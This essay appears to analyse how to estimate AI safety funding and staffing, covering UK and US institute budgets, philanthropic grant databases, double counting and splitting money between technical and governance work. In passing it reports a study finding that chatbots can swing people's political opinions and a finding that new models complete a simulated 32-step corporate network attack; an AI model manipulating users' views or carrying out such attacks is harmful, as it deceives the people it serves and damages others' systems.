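
Governments publish more about their AI institutes than companies do about their safety teams. The UK AI Security Institute's planned budget for each year to 2030 and approximate number of staff are public. But one budget pays for very different kinds of work, which makes the figures difficult to count.

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, helps AI companies make them safer, advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries, and conducts and funds research. Its research areas include alignment and control (keeping an AI system in check even if it is somewhat misaligned), which nearly everyone would call technical safety. It also studies how AI systems influence people, and some of this work is closer to political psychology. One study found that chatbots can swing people's political opinions, according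 to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's home page describes its work as "Rigorous AI research to enable advanced AI governance", so it produces technical research for the purpose of governance.

### Announced, authorised, appropriated and spent

Public money goes through several stages, and journalists tend to call all of them funding. First, a minister or legislator announces a sum. In the United States, Congress may then authorise a programme and set how much it may receive, but the money itself comes from a separate appropriation by Congress. The agency then spends some or all of that money.

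The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and proposed, then withdrew, an amendment for that amount.

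The centre has received only the $10 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the bill as authorising funding, so even if it became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million. US fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, but the spending bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on 12 November. An estimate made at the end of 2026 should therefore use $10 million and label it as the 2026 figure.

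The British figures are the amounts the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected to give the institute each year (DSIT, 2025). The department warned that actual spending might differ, since it can move money between years or take it away from programmes that underspend.

| Institute | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Planned |
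| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Not given | Announced October 2026 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Received |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $20 million a year | Not yet law | Proposed authorisation |

None of these rows shows what an institute actually spent.

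### From £240 million to an annual figure

In June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would get £240 million. Using that figure as the 2025 budget would overstate the budget by a factor of more than 3.5.

DSIT says the headline £240 million covers the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which averages £60 million a year. The department's own yearly figures are also £60 million each, so dividing the total evenly gives the right annual figure here. This is 9% less than the £66 million for the year before the new money starts. DSIT says the money is meant to maintain the institute's current operations.

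Britain's financial year runs from April to March, so calendar 2026 contains three months of the old budget (£16.5 million) and nine of the new (£45 million), for a total of £61.5 million. For comparison with American figures, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times what the American centre received in fiscal 2026.

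Dividing a budget by the number of years works less well when the budget is meant to grow. DSIT plans to give the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, £1.22 billion over the same four years. That averages £305 million a year, but the plan starts at £220 million and ends at £400 million. The average would overstate the first year's budget by 39% and understate the last year's by 24%.

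The newest British money can't yet be converted to an annual figure. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute without specifying how many years it covers. If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027, the annual budget rises from £60 million to £100 million. If the institute gets it all in one year, that year's budget is £180 million and the others don't change. Until the government publishes a schedule, an estimator can only give the range or leave the money out and say so.

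The same announcement could easily lead to an overcount. HM Treasury lists the £120 million under the heading "AI Security", together with £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, £60 million for a cyber-defence programme and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the country's computer systems. These items total £415 million, of which the institute gets 29%. Most of the rest pays for using AI against other dangers, not for making AI safe.

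The institute has also changed departments. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government decided to break up DSIT and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office. The government's website now lists the AI Security Institute as part of the Cabinet Office. If a future Cabinet Office budget has a line for the institute, an estimator who adds that amount to the one in DSIT's published plan will count the same £60 million twice.

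### Staff numbers and what they leave out

The best recent staff figure for the AI Security Institute comes from its June 2026 job advertisement *Director AISI*, which gives approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The rest work in policy, operations, delivery and national security, but the advertisement doesn't give numbers for these areas.

"Technical" is the AI Security Institute's own label, and outsiders can't easily check who is included. For example, it has advertised for a Workplace Technology Engineer in its Talent and Operations directorate. Anyone counting engineers by title would probably include this person, although the team works on the institute's internal operations, not on AI safety.

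Dividing £60 million by 200 gives £300,000 a person, which is too much to be pay alone. The advertised salary for the director is £100,000 to £162,500, with an employer's pension contribution of about 29%. If all 200 staff were paid on those terms, they would cost between £26 million and £42 million a year before payroll taxes. That would leave about £18 million to £34 million a year, minus those taxes, for computing, grants, contractors and other expenses. So even if half the institute's staff are technical, technical work may not account for half its budget.

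The AI Security Institute lists its funding of £66 million a year separately from its priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Adding the whole £1.5 billion to its budget would make no sense, because the machines also serve other researchers and will last for years. But leaving the computing out understates the cost of the institute's work, especially its technical work.

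### How existing estimates record the institutes

McAleese counted people, while a 2026 history of the field, compiled from a database of events and grants, recorded money. The two sources differ on what the institutes do and how big they are. A dash means McAleese has no entry.

| Institute | McAleese, technical FTEs | McAleese, governance FTEs | Money in the 2026 history | Main category in the history |
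|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 50 | 25 | $159 million | Field-building |
| European Union (AI Office) | – | 50 | $9.8 million | Evaluations |
| United States | – | 10 | $10 million | Evaluations |
| Canada | – | – | $36.5 million | Evaluations |
| Australia | – | – | $19.7 million | Evaluations |

McAleese's figure of 75 people at the UK institute is well below the June 2026 figure of 200. Hiring in the nine months between the two may explain part of the gap. But his figure may have been too low even in September 2025, since a budget of £66 million for 75 people is £880,000 each. The American figures have the same problem, at $10 million for 10 people, or $1 million each. Either the centre had more than 10 staff or it spent much of its money on something else. Spending per head is a quick, rough check that can show when a staff count and a budget don't describe the same organisation.

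McAleese divided the British institute's staff by job but counted all the American and European staff as governance. That is hard to justify for the American centre, whose work Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described to Congress as testing and evaluating models, according to FedScoop. Dividing the staff of all three institutes two to one, as McAleese did for the British one, would have moved 40 FTEs from governance to the technical side.

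The history instead counts the money for the American, European, Canadian and Australian institutes under evaluations, which most people would read as technical. Those four entries total $76 million, or 79% of the $96.7 million it records for evaluations. An analyst who took staff numbers from McAleese and funding from the history would therefore classify all of the EU AI Office's staff as governance but all of its money as technical.

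The history's amounts aren't annual budgets either. It describes the British figure as £100 million plus the Alignment Project, the institute's programme of grants to outside researchers. The institute says the project has awarded over £27 million, which would bring the total to about £127 million, or $159 million at $1.25 to the pound. If that is how the figure was calculated, it leaves out the £66 million for 2025/26 and the £240 million that follows. The American entry is $10 million for 2024, although the centre received the same amount in three successive years. The history therefore makes the UK institute look 16 times as large as the American one, but its latest annual budget is eight times as large.

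Each row of the database has a year and an amount but no field for how long the money should last, so the annual figures for Canada and Australia are unclear. If Canada's $36.5 million covers five years, its institute gets $7.3 million a year, less than the American centre. If it covers one year, Canada spends more than three times as much as the United States. The EU's $9.8 million looks more like a single contract or programme than the whole budget of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. Fifty officials could cost nearly that much in salaries and overheads alone.

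### Three treatments of the UK institute

One could count all of the UK institute's staff under governance because their employer is a government, divide them by job, or put government institutes in a separate category. The table applies each method to 200 staff, treating "over 100" technical staff as exactly 100.

| Treatment | Technical | Governance | Separate category | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
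| All governance | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| By job, everyone else in governance | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| By job, support staff divided in proportion | 133 | 67 | 0 | 67% |
| Own category | 0 | 0 | 200 | None |

The third row assumes that 50 of the 100 non-technical staff work in policy and national security and the other 50 in support roles. Nobody outside the institute knows the real division. If only 25 worked in policy and national security, McAleese's figure for governance, the technical share would be 80%. So the institute is between 50% and 80% technical by job, and the uncertainty is mostly about how many staff work in support roles.

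One reason to count a whole government institute as governance is that it exists to help a government decide what to do about AI. Its director advises ministers and negotiates with other countries, and the government could stop funding its research if the research stopped being useful for policy. But many of its staff do the same work as people at METR or on a company's safety team. Some of those people could join the institute and keep doing the same work, but a rule based only on employer would then count them as governance workers instead of technical researchers.

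Dividing by job avoids this, and the UK institute at least has an official figure for technical staff. This method is the most useful one for finding out what skills the field has. It works badly for institutes that don't publish such a figure, because the estimator has to invent the split, as with the 50 support staff above.

Putting government institute staff in a separate category avoids guessing who does technical work and who does governance work. This suits a table of many countries, which would otherwise need an invented split for each one. The technical share then describes only the field outside government. Readers need to see the separate category beside that share, because the 200 staff at the UK institute equal 18% of everyone in McAleese's two tables. Leaving government employees out, as Green-Lowe did, gives the same share but doesn't show how many people are excluded.

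A finer version would count only the model testers separately, as technical governance, and keep counting the alignment and control researchers as technical safety. This would require the institute to publish staff numbers for each research area. If its 100 technical staff were spread evenly over the seven areas it gives as examples, about 43 would work on safeguards, alignment and control, and about 57 on the other four (cyber misuse, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience). The real spread is surely less even. The institute's recent results on hacking, such as the finding that new models can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, suggest that it does a lot of work on cyber security.

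### Public research programmes

Governments also fund safety research through science agencies. The 2026 history lists $74 million for Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave, and $20 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a US National Science Foundation grant programme.

These programmes show most clearly why work shouldn't be classified as governance just because a government pays for it. Under that rule, a professor who uses a National Science Foundation grant to prove a theorem about neural networks would be doing AI governance, even though the agency doesn't use the theorem to decide anything. Nearly all the money in both programmes should count as technical.

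An estimator has to use the budget of the ARIA programme rather than that of the whole agency. The programme's $74 million is about £59 million at $1.25 to the pound. ARIA is due to get £1.22 billion over four years, about 20 times as much, most of it for research unrelated to AI safety.

Such programmes also make it hard to combine counts of people and money. McAleese counts one technical FTE at ARIA, which may be about right for its own staff working on safety. But if each researcher costs £150,000 a year, ARIA's £59 million programme budget would pay for about 390 person-years, or nearly 100 people for four years. Those people work at universities, companies and nonprofits, so dividing the budget by ARIA's own staff would give a meaningless figure of £59 million per person. Some of them may already appear in McAleese's table under their own employers, and others don't appear anywhere.

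### Pooled money in the Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds outside teams to work on misaligned AI. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* describes a call for proposals with a budget of over £15 million and grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. By June 2026, the institute had reported awarding over £27 million to more than 60 teams, or about £450,000 per team.

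The institute runs the project, but the £27 million comes from a coalition of public and private funders, so only part of it is the institute's own spending. The other funders may list their contributions among their own grants, and the institute's contribution may already be included in its annual budget.

Suppose that the institute puts in £12 million, another country's institute £5 million and a charitable foundation £10 million, and that all of them pay in the same year. These amounts are invented, but they add up to £27 million. The UK institute's total budget that year is £60 million, including the £12 million. An estimator who collects figures from everyone involved might add them up like this:

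| Entry | As reported | Counted once |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's budget | £60 million | £60 million |
| Other institute's contribution | £5 million | £5 million |
| Foundation's contribution | £10 million | £10 million |
| Alignment Project awards | £27 million | £0 |
| **Total** | £102 million | £75 million |

The correct total is £75 million, because the other three entries already include the money for the awards. The estimator could also keep the £27 million of awards, delete the two outside contributions and reduce the institute's budget to £48 million, which also gives £75 million. That version is better for dividing the money by type of work, since it keeps the grants separate from the institute's other activities.

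Counting the awards twice also overstates the technical share, because they all go to technical research. If the institute's other £48 million divides evenly between technical and governance work, £51 million of the £75 million is technical, or 68%. Counting the £27 million in awards twice raises that share to 76%.

The £27 million is the amount awarded, so calculating an annual figure also requires the payment dates. A recipient's accounts would show when the money arrived, but more than 60 teams in different countries publish their accounts at different times, and many university groups don't publish separate accounts.

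## Adding up grants from funders' records

Most foundations and charitable funds publish who received their money, how much and when. An estimator can therefore add up philanthropic spending on AI safety grant by grant, before deciding which side of the field any of it belongs to. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Collect the grant database of every funder that has one.
2. Keep the grants for work on AI safety or governance.
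3. Remove gifts from one funder to another if the second funder's own grants are also on the list.
4. Spread each multi-year grant over the years it covers.
5. Add the funders that publish only a yearly total.
6. State what is still missing.

The second step is hard because funders label grants for their own purposes. The database of Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, lists five general-support grants, totaling $726,000, to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned largely with AI risk. All five are under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so filtering for an AI label will miss them, while including the whole category will add work on other catastrophes. The problem is milder at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which is financed mainly by the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. It recommended about $34 million in 2025, of which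 about $29 million went to AI and most of the rest to biosecurity and other causes.

### Money that passes through two funders

McAleese's 2023 estimate of what company safety teams cost was part of a wider overview of funding, which he later extended to cover 2014 to 2024. He added up grants from the main funds (Open Philanthropy, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund) and included a category for others, which contains some large cryptocurrency gifts, such as $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to FLI. He left a $665 million gift to FLI in 2021 off the chart. He also left out smaller funds, university grants, most individual donors and the companies' own spending, so he thought the totals were probably too low.

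The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individuals, and got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, including $3.1 million in 2023. McAleese estimated that the fund spent $4.3 million on AI safety that year. Adding the two gives $7.4 million, although the people doing the work received only $4.3 million. He avoided this double counting by leaving out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the fund and keeping the fund's own grants.

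Deleting the earlier gift is usually better, since the later records show what the money paid for. About a third of the fund's grants had nothing to do with AI, which nobody could tell from Open Philanthropy's records. But this method can count money in a later year if the second funder holds it for a while. McAleese also mentions that SFF gave money to the fund but doesn't describe deleting that money from the total, so a little double counting may remain.

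By McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and SFF about $30 million, so the $3.1 million correction was only around 4% of their total.

### Grants that cover several years

Multi-year grants cause much larger errors. One reader of the overview reworked a yearly series from it that appears to be Open Philanthropy's. The middle column of this table gives the reader's figures. The last column smooths them by adding 40% of the current year's grants to 60% of the previous entry, a weighting that McAleese later adopted.

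| Year | Grants dated that year | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $6.6 million | $2.9 million |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | $19.0 million |
| 2018 | $4.3 million | $13.1 million |
| 2019 | $63.8 million | $33.4 million |
| 2020 | $19.6 million | $27.9 million |
| 2021 | $90.8 million | $53.0 million |

Open Philanthropy's yearly figures fell by 90% in 2018 and then grew fifteenfold, but the work it paid for can't have changed that much. A $30 million grant to OpenAI makes up most of the 2017 figure. In 2019 Open Philanthropy promised $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. The 2019 figure probably includes that whole grant. If so, spreading it evenly over the five years lowers the 2019 figure to $19.8 million and adds $11 million to each of the next four.

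Smoothing is a crude substitute for spreading each grant over its real length. It carries part of every grant forward as if it were paid in instalments, even if the recipient spent it all in six months. Looking up how long the ten or twenty largest grants ran, and spreading them accordingly, takes an afternoon and removes most of the jumps in the yearly totals.

Reports of a grant's size can easily leave out how many years it covers. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that can't be fully trusted, at $36 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives more than $70 million over two years. These may well be the same grant, since half of the larger sum is about $36 million. But an estimator who found only the smaller figure, and knew that the grant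 lasted two years, would halve it again and get $18 million a year.

Even a funder's total for a single year can differ between lists. SFF's own chart shows $33 million for 2023 and $41 million for 2024. The 2026 history of the field puts SFF's totals for those years at $42.3 million and $24 million. The two-year totals are closer ($74 million and $66 million), so some of the difference probably comes from counting the same grants in different years.

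### Two totals for one donor

The same history gives two amounts for Open Philanthropy. The itemised grants, each with a recipient and a year, add up to $176.8 million, while the annual totals add up to about $304.5 million. The history treats these as two measures of the same money and never adds them together.

The itemised figure is 58% of the other, but it includes the $55 million for CSET, while the annual totals seem to be mostly for technical work. So the list of grants probably misses more than the $128 million difference between the two figures. The annual totals are uncertain too. For 2024 the history uses about $28 million, from Open Philanthropy's grant database, but notes that Open Philanthropy put its own spending on technical safety at about $50 million.

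The history separates four kinds of money:

| Kind of money | Amount recorded | Why adding it to the others goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants | $763.6 million | Already contains part of each donor's annual total |
| Donors' annual totals | $304.5 million for Open Philanthropy | Contains many of the itemised grants |
| Venture capital | $268.5 million | Investors expect a return, and start-ups spend some of it on products and sales |
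| Pledges, budgets and field-wide estimates | No total | Pledges may never become grants, and estimates already contain the budgets |

Ignoring these distinctions and adding the first three rows to one large pledge would give a total of $1.5 billion. A usable total from the history requires a single series for each donor. Government budgets make up $339 million of the itemised money and a corporate fund $9 million, which leaves $415 million from philanthropists. Using annual totals for Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and itemised grants for everyone else, raises the philanthropic total to about $540 million for all years.

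The large pledge came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. According to the history, the fund pledged about $160 million when it started, but only $18.7 million can be traced to named AI safety grants. McAleese used the fund's own grant database to estimate that it gave $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. He excluded anything after 1 August because recipients had to return many of the later grants in the bankruptcy, and he warned that even $32 million might be too high if some earlier grants never arrived. Part of the pledge may also have been for causes other than AI. An estimate made in summer 2022 could therefore have used any of these three figures, the largest more than eight times the smallest, and nobody would have known yet which was closest.

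Venture capital investments are becoming harder to separate from grants because some donors now make both. Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. One database could therefore record a payment as AI safety funding while another records the same payment as a donation to fight malaria.

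### The totals for 2025 and 2026

The most current list of funders is in the bulletin, which Manifund updates regularly. Manifund is a website where people post proposals and donors fund them in public. The figures below are from 1 November 2026. The totals are sums of the rows, and a dash means Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
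| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its allocation to all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring materials since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit of its plans for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | A plan in a job advertisement |
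| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | One completed round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Its forecast for a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly extrapolation |
| **Total** | $566 million | $1,852 million | |

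The bulletin's total for 2025, $566 million, is higher than the $540 million that the history yields for philanthropy in all years. The history had no annual total for Open Philanthropy in 2025, and it lists $9 million in all for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, compared with $60 million in the bulletin for 2025 alone. The bulletin also covers a wider field than McAleese's overview, so the rise from roughly $80 million in 2023 to the bulletin's total exaggerates how fast funding grew, though it certainly grew a lot.

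Coefficient Giving's $409 million comes from two of its funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3 million, and the Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund lists 43, worth $85 million. Manifund counts every grant from both funds. If none of the second fund's grants concerned AI, the 2025 total would drop to $481 million. The true figure is presumably between that and Manifund's total.

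Figures from other sources allow three corrections to the 2025 column. Removing SFF's grants for other causes subtracts $6 million. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund's website, so that money is counted in two rows. FLI isn't in the table, and it lists eight grants for 2025 totalling $7.1 million. After all three changes the total is still about $566 million, and the treatment of the $85 million affects it far more than these corrections do.

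The total also counts grants awarded in 2025, not money spent that year. For instance, it includes a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety. Spreading that grant over its three years would lower the 2025 total by $17 million, but a consistent estimate would also have to add the 2025 instalments of grants from earlier years.

The 2026 column is much weaker. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is an allocation for the year, and it covers catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. It's also easy to confuse with two other figures, since a web search for the funder's name and the amount could bring up any of the three. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes together in 2025, and *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes another $1 billion for global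 health charities in 2026.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. In June it was finalising more than $130 million in AI grants, in a programme that also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Across all its programmes, it had announced $815 million in commitments by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements rather than payments. Someone estimating payments would have to use about a quarter of the announced sum, and still wouldn't know how much of that was for AI safety.

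Expected figures can also change quickly. In an earlier edition of the bulletin, Longview's figure for 2026 was $350 million, because its running total had risen by $177 million in half a year and the compiler doubled that. The figure is now $200 million, while SFF's has risen from $30 million to $64 million.

Overlaps are a bigger problem in 2026 than they were in McAleese's data, since more of the funders now give money to one another. Lightcone Commons lets several donors fund the same applicants through a shared process, and its first-round donors include Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. Moskovitz is also one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving, and he supplied $29 million of SFF's 2026 round. If Coefficient Giving includes that $29 million in its own $1 billion, the money is counted twice. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August with about $3.7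 million left. It is spending about $2.8 million of that, mostly through Lightcone, and has given the other $0.9 million to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Manifund acknowledges that some money is counted in more than one row, but thinks this doesn't change the overall picture much. That is probably right while one funder makes up more than half of the column.

Some of the money in a list of awards may also never be paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table marks some amounts as matching pledges, which depend on other donors giving too. For the AI Alignment Foundation, it shows $29,000 from Tallinn plus a matching pledge of $277,000, and $1,541,000 from Moskovitz. The foundation may get $1.57 million or $1.85 million, depending on what other donors give.

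The sums that might be given after 2026 are large enough to far exceed any total of recorded grants. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs. At the company's market value in its first days of trading, 5% is roughly $50 billion to $88 billion. These are pledges to charity, not to AI safety, and they belong in the history's fourth category until somebody makes a grant. Like some current budgets, they also depend on how well the AI industry does. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, in which case a crash would reduce giving by several funders in the table at once.

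### What the public databases lack

Coefficient Giving's database is the most important single record of AI safety grants, but it is missing some large ones. In July 2026 the organisation announced $160 million for Resolution, a group that had merged with the research organisation Timaeus. Manifund calls this Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. By November the database still didn't include that grant, the Redwood grant, or $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

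These three grants total at least $240 million. The two funds together listed $287 million for 2026 by mid-October, so the database included only a little over half of the $527 million publicly known. The other $470 million or so of the $1 billion allocation may be for other risks, not yet awarded, or awarded without an announcement.

The database for 2025 may also be incomplete. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it had committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, which is more than the $324.3 million in its main AI fund. Some of the $351 million could be in the GCR Opportunities Fund, so this doesn't prove that grants are missing. But Coefficient Giving didn't mention policy grants when it described the $351 million, and the $409 million presumably includes them.

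Old entries change as well. The 2025 figure for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient Giving moved or relabelled some grants. Two people can correctly add up the same database a month apart and get different totals, so an estimate should include the download date.

The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants totalling $30.6 million since 2017, while its payout chart shows 823 totalling $35.5 million, so about 14% of the money is missing from the database. The gap varies by year. The two sources agree exactly for 2025 (20 grants worth $1,156,340) but differ by a factor of two for 2026. Applying the same percentage correction to every year would therefore make the 2025 figure less accurate.

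Some funders have no public list of grants to correct. The EA Forum entry on Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, gives its 2025 grants as around $30 million and names a few past recipients. An estimator can add the $30 million to a total but can't subtract any part that went to another funder, or check how much went to Macroscopic's other interests, such as animal welfare. The entry also mentions early investments in Anthropic, which aren't grants.

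In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a database meant to bring all these records together. By November it tracked $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders. Users can search it by recipient or funder and break the money down by cause. Programs collect most of the entries from funders' websites. Where a funder publishes no figure, Trace includes a rough estimate and labels it as one.

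For some funders, most of the money Trace records is estimated. It puts the Tactical Opportunities Fund at $47 million over its lifetime, but only 9% of that, about $4 million, is in individual grants. The other $43 million is an estimate that can be used in a total but not to find out what the money did. The database also includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes, because they came with the records of Coefficient Giving and EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund. Anyone who downloads it needs to filter by cause first, and then look for money passed from one funder to another.

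Trace's total rose from $2.8 billion at its launch to $3.5 billion in about three months. Donors may have given some of the extra $700 million in that time, but a new database also grows when its makers find old grants, so the rise is not a reliable measure of how fast the field's funding is growing.

### A critic's total

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement that worries about existential risk from AI, has published several totals of her own. In a post on X, she corrected two earlier totals, $500 million and $883 million, because neither included FLI's $665 million. She put the corrected totals closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By October 2026 her total was $2.879 billion.

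McAleese and Weiss-Blatt made different choices about whether to include the FLI gift. It belongs in a total of what donors have given, because a donor gave the money to an organisation concerned with AI risk, but it's a poor guide to what anyone has spent. One of McAleese's readers expected FLI to pay out a tenth of the fortune every year, which would have raised McAleese's annual total by half. FLI made $7.1 million of grants in 2025, about 1% of the gift, although it also runs its own programmes. A running total can count either the gift or the grants FLI later makes from it, but not both. If the $2.879 billion includes the gift, the gift makes up 23% of it.

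Her total is about five times the sum of the bulletin's 2025 column, so it can't be close to the field's annual budget. It is plausible as a sum of many years' gifts and commitments, since it is fairly close to Trace's $3.5 billion, and it supports the claim that the movement no longer runs on very little money. It can't show how much money is available for lobbying, because it combines funding for interpretability research with funding for campaigns.

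A sum also can't show that the recipients act together. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has portrayed the movement as a single machine. Fortune (2025) quotes a student who writes about effective altruism and disagrees, and points out that Weiss-Blatt's own map of the field has hundreds of separate entries, including university laboratories and blogs. The two views are partly compatible, because hundreds of organisations can disagree about nearly everything and still depend on the same few donors, as the bulletin's first row suggests. Measuring that dependence requires each recipient's income by donor, which a grand total doesn't include.

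### Checking the total against recipients' accounts

An estimator can check a total from funders' records against recipients' accounts. To do this, the estimator takes each organisation's yearly spending, subtracts anything it passed on to other organisations on the list and anything paid for by customers or governments, and adds up the rest. If the total is $500 million from funders' records and $300 million from the accounts, either the recipients are saving a lot of money or one of the lists is wrong.

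*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that funders committed more than $30 million to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in 2025. The main funders include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET. An estimator can search their databases for grants to FAR.AI and compare the total with the $30 million. Any shortfall is a measure of how incomplete the databases are, at least for organisations like this one.

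CSET's presence on that list creates a risk of double counting, because CSET started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. If some of that money went on to FAR.AI, adding up both grants would count it twice. Adding up the two organisations' spending would too, unless the estimator subtracts CSET's grants to FAR.AI.

The $30 million also can't be compared directly with a year's spending. Suppose that FAR.AI's funders promised exactly $30 million in 2025, to be paid equally over three years, and that FAR.AI increases its spending as it hires:

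| Year | Promised | Paid | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $30 million | $10 million | $8 million |
| 2026 | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2027 | $0 | $10 million | $12 million |

All three columns add up to $30 million, and each is correct. Someone who compares the funders' $30 million for 2025 with the $8 million in FAR.AI's accounts would think most of the money was missing. Using income instead of spending may not help, because American nonprofits generally record an unconditional promise as income in the year they receive the promise.

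American nonprofits' tax returns are public, but many small projects don't file one. They receive their money through another charity, and it appears in that charity's accounts. For example, SFF's 2026 table lists $351,000 for AI Impacts, a small research group, with MIRI as the receiving charity. An estimator who adds AI Impacts' budget to MIRI's full accounts will count that money twice, and one who looks for AI Impacts' own return may conclude that the grant never arrived. Individual researchers file nothing public, so the only record of their grants is the funder's. Tax returns also come out long after the year they cover, so at the end of 2026 this check works well for 2023 or 2024, before most of the recent growth, but only partly for 2025.

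## Dividing the money between technical and governance work

A list of grants shows how much each funder gave and to whom, but an estimator still has to decide what the money was for. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving recommended $28.7 million over three years to expand FAR.AI's technical research team, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), a website that copies grant descriptions from funders. The site's *FAR.AI* page also lists a grant from the same year of $6.65 million over two years, for events and outreach to build the fields of safety research and governance. In the first half of 2026, FAR.AI got $500,000 for tests of whether AI models manipulate people, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

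An estimator who classifies funding by recipient would count all $35.8 million as technical, since FAR.AI is mainly a research group. One who classifies it by purpose would count the $6.65 million as field-building, and might count the $500,000 as governance because FAR.AI is developing the tests for the EU AI Office. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes the money as support for research and field-building together, so it doesn't help with dividing it.

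### How a grant gets its label

Sorting grants by the name of the funder's programme is the quickest method, but it is unreliable because funders design programmes to organise their own work and sometimes move a project from one to another. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from different countries. The foundation filed the 2025 grant, of $300,000, under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant, of $150,000, under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", though nothing in the descriptions suggests that the dialogues had changed. Other programmes are too broad to help, such as EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, which was set up for technical safety, governance and field-building.

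Labelling grants by recipient works for a small interpretability group or a law institute, but not for FAR.AI. Labelling them by stated purpose fits the definitions of technical safety and governance more closely, but many large grants are for "general support", which means the recipient decides how to use the money.

Someone sorting thousands of grants may have to search the descriptions for words such as "policy" or "interpretability", or have an AI model read and label them. Manifund (2026) says that AI assigned most of the cause tags in Trace, its grant database, and that they may be inaccurate. Anyone who checks such a classifier should measure its errors in dollars. If a database has 99 grants of $100,000 and one of $10 million, a classifier that mislabels only the largest grant will be right on 99% of grants but misclassify about half the money.

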